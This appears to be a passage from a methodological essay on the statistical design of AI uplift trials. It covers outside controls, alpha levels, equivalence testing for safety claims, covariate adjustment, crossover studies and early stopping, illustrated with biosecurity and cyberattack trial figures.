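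Naming one predictor and one analysis in advance prevents the problem. A team can also safely compare predictors on the study's own data if it hides the assignments and picks the predictor that best predicts everyone's results. If AI made no difference, the team would have made the same choice under any assignment, so a randomization test keeps its stated rate. Hong and colleagues' change of test was safe for the same reason. If the team has already searched with the assignments visible, it can still keep the stated rate by repeating the whole search for every re-drawn assignment, provided it recorded everything it tried.

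### Counting outsiders as controls

Recruiting novices to work for weeks without AI is expensive, so a team may want to add people from an earlier study, or people simulated by a language model, to its control arm. These outside controls were not randomized, so any difference between them and the study's own participants becomes part of the estimated effect.

Suppose 20% of novices succeed with or without AI. A trial has 79 people per arm, and the team adds 400 simulated controls to the control arm, of whom only 12% succeed because the model underestimates novices. The combined control arm then has a success rate of 13.3%, so the estimated uplift averages 6.7 points when the true uplift is zero. The larger control arm also cuts the standard error from 6.4 points to 4.8. A one-sided 5% test would give a false positive about 40% of the time, or about 55% of the time with 10,000 simulated controls.

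The next table gives the error rates for biases of different sizes. The last column is for an effect that the test would detect 80% of the time if there were no bias.

| Bias from outside controls, in standard errors | False positives, one-sided 5% test | Chance of detecting the real effect |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (controls look too successful) | 0.4% | 44% |
| 0 | 5% | 80% |
| +0.5 | 13% | 91% |
| +1 (controls look too unsuccessful) | 26% | 97% |
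| +2 | 64% | Over 99% |

The direction of the bias is hard to guess. Forecasters of Active Site's trial overestimated how well the internet arm would do, so simulated controls based on their forecasts would have looked too successful and could have hidden a real uplift.

Dynamic borrowing methods give the outside controls less weight when their results differ from those of the real controls. This helps when the difference is large. But the success rate of 79 real controls has a standard error of 4.5 points, so the 8-point gap in the example could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

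Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, showed that this problem affects borrowing methods in general. The outside data are fixed numbers by the time researchers test their results, so a rule for combining the two sources determines which results of the trial itself count as significant. If that rule must keep false positives at 5% whatever the true control rate is, it can't have more power than the best rule that ignores the outside data. Borrowing, including dynamic borrowing, therefore typically gains no power when Type I errors are strictly controlled.

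When borrowing outside controls seems to add power, it has usually also raised the false positive rate. The trial with 79 people per arm has 88% power to detect a rise from 20% to 40% with a one-sided 5% test. Raising alpha to 26% would give it 98% power without any outside controls.

This result doesn't apply to covariate adjustment, even though its predictions may also come from outside data. Outside controls provide a guess about the control arm's average that the trial can't fully check. Covariate adjustment instead uses predictions to account for differences between the trial's own participants, and randomization ensures that any error in those predictions affects both arms alike.

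Bayesian statisticians reply that strict control of false positives is the wrong standard because it has to hold for every possible success rate in the control group, including rates that good earlier evidence makes very unlikely. If five similar trials all found that about 6% of novices succeed without AI, a researcher who ignores them in the sixth wastes information. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues partly agree. They conclude that anyone who wants to use outside data has to replace strict control with a more suitable measure.

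US drug regulation has moved some way towards this view. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), which summarizes draft guidance from January 2026, covers borrowing from earlier trials, the choice of success criteria and ways to check a design's performance. According to Cytel's *FDA's Bayesian Guidance* (2026), the FDA accepts in the draft that a fixed limit on false positives can be the wrong standard for a trial that borrows outside information. The draft is not binding. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the drug-industry trade group BIO asked the FDA to explain when it still expects such a limit and when one is optional.

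The draft limits companies' discretion. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) stresses that companies should justify their success criteria and their assumptions about outside data, and should usually evaluate beforehand how the design would perform.

The strength of the Bayesian argument depends on the quality of the earlier evidence. A drug company may have records of hundreds of patients with the same disease who received the same standard care. Uplift researchers have only a few earlier trials, which used different tasks and participants, and simulated novices have not been shown to match real ones in a laboratory. For now, a team that uses outside controls should treat the randomized comparison as its main result, report the combined analysis separately, and publish a table like the one above for its own design.

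### A stricter alpha

Even an analysis with a false positive rate of exactly 5% may produce too many false positives for a new field. Suppose that one in ten of the effects researchers look for is real, and every study has 80% power. With an alpha of 5%, 36% of the significant results would be false. With an alpha of 0.5%, about 5% would be. A 2018 proposal by Benjamin and colleagues to redefine statistical significance is based on this kind of reasoning, and *Principles and Guidelines* adopts the proposal for new causal claims about AI. It justifies the stricter alpha on the grounds that early studies set precedents, researchers have many choices to make, and decisions about releasing AI systems depend on the results. It allows a looser alpha for direct replications and for registered studies with more than 1,000 people per group.

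The stricter standard needs about 70% more people for the same 80% power with a two-sided test. Adjustment alone would make up for this only if the predictions explained 41% of the variance, which means a within-arm correlation of 0.64. Without more people or such predictions, the study of 20% against 40% with 79 people per arm would detect the effect only half the time.

*Principles and Guidelines* also suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations where a field has no better benchmark. Detecting an effect of that size at the stricter alpha takes 167 to 296 people per arm. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had 110 people in total.

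The case for a stricter alpha also depends on how often the effects being tested are real. If half are real, 6% of the significant results would be false at the usual alpha, and a stricter one helps much less. Uplift researchers often have good reason to expect some effect, because AI already performs well at related tasks.

A low alpha suits a company that claims its AI system makes people more productive, because a false positive would mislead its customers. In a study of dangerous abilities, a false positive may lead to unnecessary safeguards or a delayed release, while a missed effect may lead a company to release a model that helps people build weapons. Lowering alpha without adding participants makes a missed effect more likely.

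Suppose a biosecurity study estimates an uplift of 15 points with a standard error of 6. The p-value is 0.012, which is significant at 5% but not at 0.5%. A reader who takes "not significant" to mean "no uplift" would dismiss a result that is more compatible with an uplift of 25 points than with none. *Principles and Guidelines* instead recommends treating p-values as a continuous scale and describing evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong.

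### Claiming that a model adds no dangerous uplift

Showing that a model is safe requires a different test. The team first decides how much uplift would be dangerous, then checks whether the upper confidence limit falls below that amount. A false positive in this test means declaring a dangerous model safe, so alpha limits the chance of the error that matters most. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests a related method, equivalence testing, for studies where researchers expect little or no effect. Equivalence testing checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore.

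Showing that uplift is below a danger level can take a large study. Suppose that 20% of novices succeed with or without AI, and the team wants to rule out an uplift of 10 percentage points. With a one-sided alpha of 5%, the team needs 198 people per arm for an 80% chance of ruling it out. With 79 per arm, the chance is a little less than half. If AI really adds 5 points, which is still below the danger level, the team needs 860 per arm for the same 80% chance.

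The danger level also needs a stated scale. The upper limit in Active Site's trial sounds small when expressed as 7 percentage points, but not when expressed as a 2.62-fold increase. Hong and colleagues conclude from their pooled model, which has the same 2.62-fold limit, that uplift is probably modest. Someone who regards a doubling as dangerous can't draw that conclusion.

Errors in the analysis can make a dangerous model look safe. If the true uplift is exactly at the danger level, the chance of declaring the model safe is 5% with a correct 5% test. Centring the predictions on each arm's average makes the standard error too small, which would raise this chance to 12% if the predictions explained half of the variance. Using outside controls whose success rate looks too high by one standard error would raise it to 26%.

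Poor execution has a similar effect. When control participants secretly use AI, or people in the AI arm ignore it, the two arms become more alike. Researchers often call this conservative because it makes a false claim of benefit less likely, but it also makes a false claim of safety more likely. A developer that wants to show its model is safe therefore has an incentive to run a careless trial, and reviewers should check compliance as closely as the confidence limit. Only 4 of Active Site's 76 internet participants reported any use of AI, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions, but a study conducted online couldn't assume the same.

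The right alpha depends on how bad each kind of error is. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is 20 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, then safeguards are worth adding once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. A p-value doesn't give that probability, which also depends on how likely the danger seemed before the study.

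## How much smaller or cheaper a study could become

A prediction reduces the number of people a study needs by about the share of variance it explains, so the reduction depends on how predictable the outcome is. The table gives four examples, each with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power. Some of the inputs come from real trials and others are assumptions.

| Outcome | People per arm | Variance explained | People per arm after adjustment |
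|---|---|---|---|
| Completing all three virus tasks, 6.6% against 12.3% | 316 | 10% | 284 |
| Growing cells, 55% against 69% | 156 | 8% | 143 |
| Novices completing a cyberattack, 30% against 48% | 88 | 22% | 69 |
| Change of opinion, 0.1 standard deviations | 1,237 | 64% | 446 |

### Biosecurity

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6% of the internet arm completed all three core tasks. If AI doubled the odds of success, 12.3% of the AI arm would complete them. Detecting that rise would take 316 people per arm, or 437 at the 90% power the team planned for.

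Suppose a quarter of novices have a 20% chance of finishing and the rest have a 2% chance. A forecaster who knew each person's group would explain only 10% of the variance, because most of the stronger group would fail too. If the forecast worked equally well in both arms, the required sample size would fall from 437 to 393. A real forecast would save less, since it would put some people in the wrong group.

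A forecast would have to explain about 76% of the variance for 76 people per arm to give 80% power. That would require success to be almost determined in advance, for example if one novice in twelve had a 78% chance of finishing and everyone else had none.

A larger effect would reduce the number of participants needed much more than a forecast would. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the AI arm's conversations and found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice, while models from 2026 were more accurate. If newer models raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, a trial with 90% power would need only 88 people per arm. But a trial of that size would probably miss a doubling of the odds, which is a rise of only 6 points.

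Cell culture is easier to study because about half of the internet arm succeeded at it. The reasoning test explained about 8% of the variance in that outcome. Suppose the trial, with its 153 people, had been looking for a rise in the success rate from 55% to 69%. Adjusting for the test would have increased its power only from about 54% to 57%.

Even the 8% is uncertain. The 95% interval for the test's odds ratio per standard deviation is 1.24 to 2.94, which corresponds to between 1% and 19% of the variance. Participants also took the test only at the end.

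### Cybersecurity

RAND ran a randomized trial of hacking for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people of different skill levels, half of them with AI, attempted three simulated attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 percentage points among technical participants. The estimates were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks.

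Suppose 30% of novices can complete the easiest attack without AI. Detecting a rise to 48% would take 88 novices per arm, or 176 in total, which is more people than the trial had across all skill levels. If the novices took a skill test beforehand, and their scores correlated at 0.6 with an underlying score on the attack, the test would explain about 22% of the variance in who finishes. Adjusting for the test scores would then reduce the number needed to 69 per arm.

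The 5-point difference among technical participants is too small to detect with a feasible sample. If 60% of them succeed without AI, detecting a rise to 65% takes more than 1,100 people per arm, and adjusting for the same kind of pre-test would only reduce that to about 900.

A correlation of 0.6 may also be too optimistic for a study that analyses each skill level separately, because a test distinguishes beginners from professionals more easily than it distinguishes one beginner from another. If the variance in test scores within a skill level is half that of the whole group, a correlation of 0.6 in the whole group drops to about 0.47 within the level.

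The effect to plan for may have changed here too. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, that the AI available by April 2026 made hacking much more accessible to people without special expertise than the 2025 models had.

### Persuasion

Persuasion studies could shrink by the largest percentage, because people's opinions before a conversation predict their opinions after it. They also recruit the most people. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes two years of studies with over 80,000 participants.

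The 64% in the table assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the two answers. At 0.6, a study would need 792 people per arm instead of 446. A team that asks for opinions beforehand and adjusts for them already has this reduction in sample size. If a language model's forecast then explained 5% of the remaining variance, the number needed per arm at a correlation of 0.8 would fall only from 446 to 423.

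### What the savings are worth

The largest percentage saving is in the cheapest kind of study. If each online participant costs $3, cutting a two-arm persuasion study from 1,237 to 446 people per arm saves less than $5,000. The same cut in a study with 20 arms would save about $47,000.

Laboratory trials cost far more per person, but much of the cost is fixed. In a post published by METR, an organizer of Active Site's trial puts its cost at $1.9 million and says most of it was fixed. If 30% of the cost varied with the number of participants, each participant added about $3,700, and recruiting 10% fewer people would have saved $57,000, or 3% of the total.

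The perfect forecast would save a larger share of the cost in a trial large enough to detect a doubling of the odds. At the same prices, that trial would need 437 people per arm and cost about $4.6 million, of which the forecast would save about $330,000, or 7%. In practice, the trial would cost more, because 874 people would also need more laboratories and staff.

The organizer thinks the main constraint is skilled staff, especially people who can run operations, rather than money. Four people spent more than a year setting up the trial. They had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants, and most of this work would be the same for 140 participants as for 153.

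A smaller trial may not be faster either. According to the post, AI companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Everyone in Active Site's trial worked over the same eight weeks, so fewer participants would not have shortened it. A smaller sample saves time mainly when a team has to recruit participants one by one.

Savings matter more when a study needs scarce experts. Trinity's *Calling for top cyber talent*, a recruitment notice for a study of expert hackers, offers each expert $2,000 for about ten hours. An uplift trial designed to detect a difference of 0.7 standard deviations would need 52 experts, who would cost $104,000 at that rate. Adjusting for a pre-test that has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome would reduce this to about 34 experts and $68,000. Needing 18 fewer experts may matter more than saving $36,000, because a team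 that can find only 40 suitable people could run the smaller study but not the larger one.

One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues about using staggered product releases as a source of data. Companies often release a product to some customers before others, and if they choose the order at random, researchers can compare the two groups at little extra cost. This could work well for studies of productivity, but not for studies of how to make a virus.

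### Counting steps

A team can often gain more precision by changing the outcome measure than by predicting the outcome. Paskov and colleagues report that several practitioners recommended measuring parts of a task.

Suppose researchers record how far each participant gets on a five-level scale, and participants spread evenly over the levels. If AI doubles the odds of getting past each level, a one-sided 5% test with 90% power needs about 112 people per arm. The study of final success needs 437 per arm for the same odds ratio. A trial the size of Active Site's would have about 78% power with the five-level outcome, compared with the 36% that Hong and colleagues calculated for final success.

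Hong and colleagues also analysed their trial this way. They found the AI arm ahead on 21 of 22 steps, and fitted a Bayesian ordinal model for each of four tasks to compare how far people in the two arms got. The probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks. This is suggestive but not conclusive, and it leaves open whether more people would finish with AI.

A score that gives every step equal weight could show uplift because AI makes people quicker to try. In the DNA task, the first steps were reporting a start and requesting any materials, correct or not. People with AI made their first request sooner, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate as people without it. Aguirre and colleagues likewise found that uplift for novices was strongest on the first questions of each attack.

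An analysis of steps also assumes that help with early steps will eventually lead to more successes. Hong and colleagues think it may, since people who get further are probably closer to finishing. But if the last step is the hard one, AI could bring many more people up to it without helping anyone past it. A biosecurity team could make progress its main outcome and also report final success. Experts could choose the steps and their weights before the trial.

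Time is another graded outcome. In the cell culture task, the AI arm's advantage was about 2.3 standard errors measured by time to success, but only 1.7 measured by success rates. If the success rates stayed the same, the trial would have needed about 80% more people for the difference in success rates to reach 2.3 standard errors. This is a single result, so the usual gain could be much smaller.

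Analyses of completion time should include people who never finish. AI may affect who finishes, so a comparison of finishers alone is no longer randomized. Aguirre and colleagues make such a comparison when they report that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Giving each person several tasks

Averaging each person's scores on several tasks reduces the effect of luck on any one task. If scores on different tasks have a correlation of 0.3 within an arm, the average of four tasks has 48% of the variance of a single score, so the study needs about half as many people. Each additional task helps less, and the variance can't fall below 30% of a single score's, because lasting differences between people remain.

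*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, got a fairly clear result for a study of only 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at eight hacking tasks. Those who had code written by AI completed 0.88 more steps on average than those with only the internet (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71).

A second analysis combined the effects from the eight tasks and was not significant. It estimated a 59% chance (interval 46% to 72%) that a randomly chosen person with AI-written code would do better than a randomly chosen person without it. Che and colleagues attribute the lack of significance partly to having only eight tasks. Drawing conclusions about hacking in general requires enough tasks as well as enough people, and forecasts of who will succeed don't make up for having too few tasks.

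Splitting large tasks into smaller ones can also help, because it gives a study more tasks to randomize. Becker and colleagues asked their developers to do this where reasonable. They also asked them to rate their experience with each type of task, which provided another possible covariate.

### Working both with and without AI

In a crossover study, each person works under both conditions, so differences in ability largely cancel out. Suppose AI raises scores by 0.5 standard deviations. An ordinary trial with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power needs 50 people per arm, or 100 in all. A crossover study needs only 25 people if each does one task with AI and one without, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.5. Adjusting the ordinary trial for a pre-test with the same correlation would only reduce it from 100 people to about 75.

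The weakness is carry-over, where the first condition affects performance in the second. Suppose the true uplift is 20 points, and people who use AI first learn enough from it to do 8 points better when they later work without it. Their apparent uplift is 12 points, while it is still 20 for people who start without AI. If half start with each condition, the estimate averages 16 points, and recruiting more people won't correct it. In a safety study, this error makes the model look less dangerous than it is.

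Carry-over can also make the uplift look too large, because someone who has already struggled with a similar task may ask the AI better questions.

An experiment on hackers' psychology for IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, used two common precautions. The researchers made two versions of each hacking challenge, with similar goals but enough differences to limit learning from one to the other. They also varied the order of the treatment and control conditions between two groups of participants. Varying the order cancels the ordinary benefit of practice, because each condition comes second equally often, but it doesn't cancel the benefit of having learned from AI, which only one group gets.

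Testing for carry-over is much harder than measuring uplift, because it requires a comparison between different people. In the study with 25 people, the standard error for the carry-over effect would be about 3.5 times as large as that for the uplift. A team would probably miss a carry-over large enough to matter, so it should use a crossover only when it has good reason to expect little learning between tasks.

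Chen and colleagues show that in a crossover study, where each person works under both conditions, the relevant correlation is between the predicted and real differences in that person's results. A useful forecast therefore has to identify the people who gain most from AI, which is harder than identifying able people, and a forecast that does only the latter adds little.

### Stopping early

A study can also need fewer participants if it stops once the answer is clear, but the team must plan for this in advance. Testing at the 5% level both halfway through and at the end raises the false positive rate to about 8%. The O'Brien–Fleming rule keeps the rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.005 at the halfway point and below 0.048 at the end.

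With this rule, a study designed for 80% power needs less than 1% more people if it runs to the end. If the true effect is the one the team planned for, the study stops halfway about 21% of the time, so its average size is about 10% smaller. If the effect is 1.5 times as large, the average size is 28% smaller. These reductions don't require forecasts, but a study that stops early has a wider confidence interval and tends to overestimate the effect.

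A team may also plan to stop early if a significant result becomes unlikely. In a study of dangerous abilities, stopping early saves money but doesn't show that the model is safe, because an unfinished study rules out even less than a full one.

Early stopping would not have reduced the number of participants in Active Site's trial, because all of them started together. It would work better if participants enrolled in successive groups. The METR post suggests that if decision-makers needed constant evidence, a trial could run continuously and recruit new people as new models came out. Each group would need its own randomized controls, because the models and people's skill with AI change between groups.

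### When the correlation is uncertain

The riskiest way to make a study smaller is to recruit fewer people from the start because the team expects a good forecast. The study comparing 20% with 40% success needs 79 people per arm for 80% power in a two-sided 5% test. A team that expects a correlation of 0.6 between forecasts and outcomes could recruit only 51 per arm. If the correlation turns out to be 0.2, power is only 63%, so the study is much more likely to miss a real effect, although the false positive rate is still 5%.

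A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. If it finds a correlation of 0.5 among 30 people, the 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.73, so the study might need 77 people per arm or only 37. It is safer to plan with a correlation near the bottom of the interval, or to recruit the full number and treat any gain from the forecast as extra precision.

Published figures can understate a model's accuracy as well as overstate it. Chen and colleagues point out that an R-squared calculated from a model's raw errors is never higher than the squared correlation. A team that uses this R-squared to plan its sample size will therefore err toward recruiting too many people, provided the model works as well on the new participants.

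The team can also check the correlation partway through without learning which arm anyone is in:

1. Combine the results so far, with the arms hidden.
2. Fit a regression of the results on the saved predictions, using the same kind of prediction for everyone.
3. Put the variance that remains into the sample-size formula, keeping the original target effect.
4. Recruit more people if necessary, up to a maximum set in advance.

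Suppose the team that planned for 51 people per arm makes this check after 50 people in total and finds that the predictions explain 4% of the variance. The overall success rate is 30%, so the combined variance is 0.21. The average variance within the arms is 0.20, which is lower because the combined figure also reflects the difference between the arms. Using the combined variance, the formula gives 80 people per arm, slightly more than the 76 the study needs, and the team can still recruit them.

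Because nobody sees the difference between the arms, this check has little effect on the false positive rate. It could reveal who is in which arm if AI's effect were large enough to split the results into two clusters. The check is also imprecise, since an observed correlation of 0.6 among 50 people has a confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.75. The team should therefore use it only to add people if the forecast is weaker than expected, not to shrink the study.

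The same check can show that a guess about success rates was wrong. Nine of Active Site's 153 participants completed the core tasks. Even if all nine had been in the AI arm, the difference would have been 12 points, well short of the 21.6 points Hong and colleagues had planned for. By the time they saw the low numbers, it was too late to recruit more people. If they had run the trial in two groups, one after the other, they could have enlarged the second group or changed its main outcome to progress through the steps.
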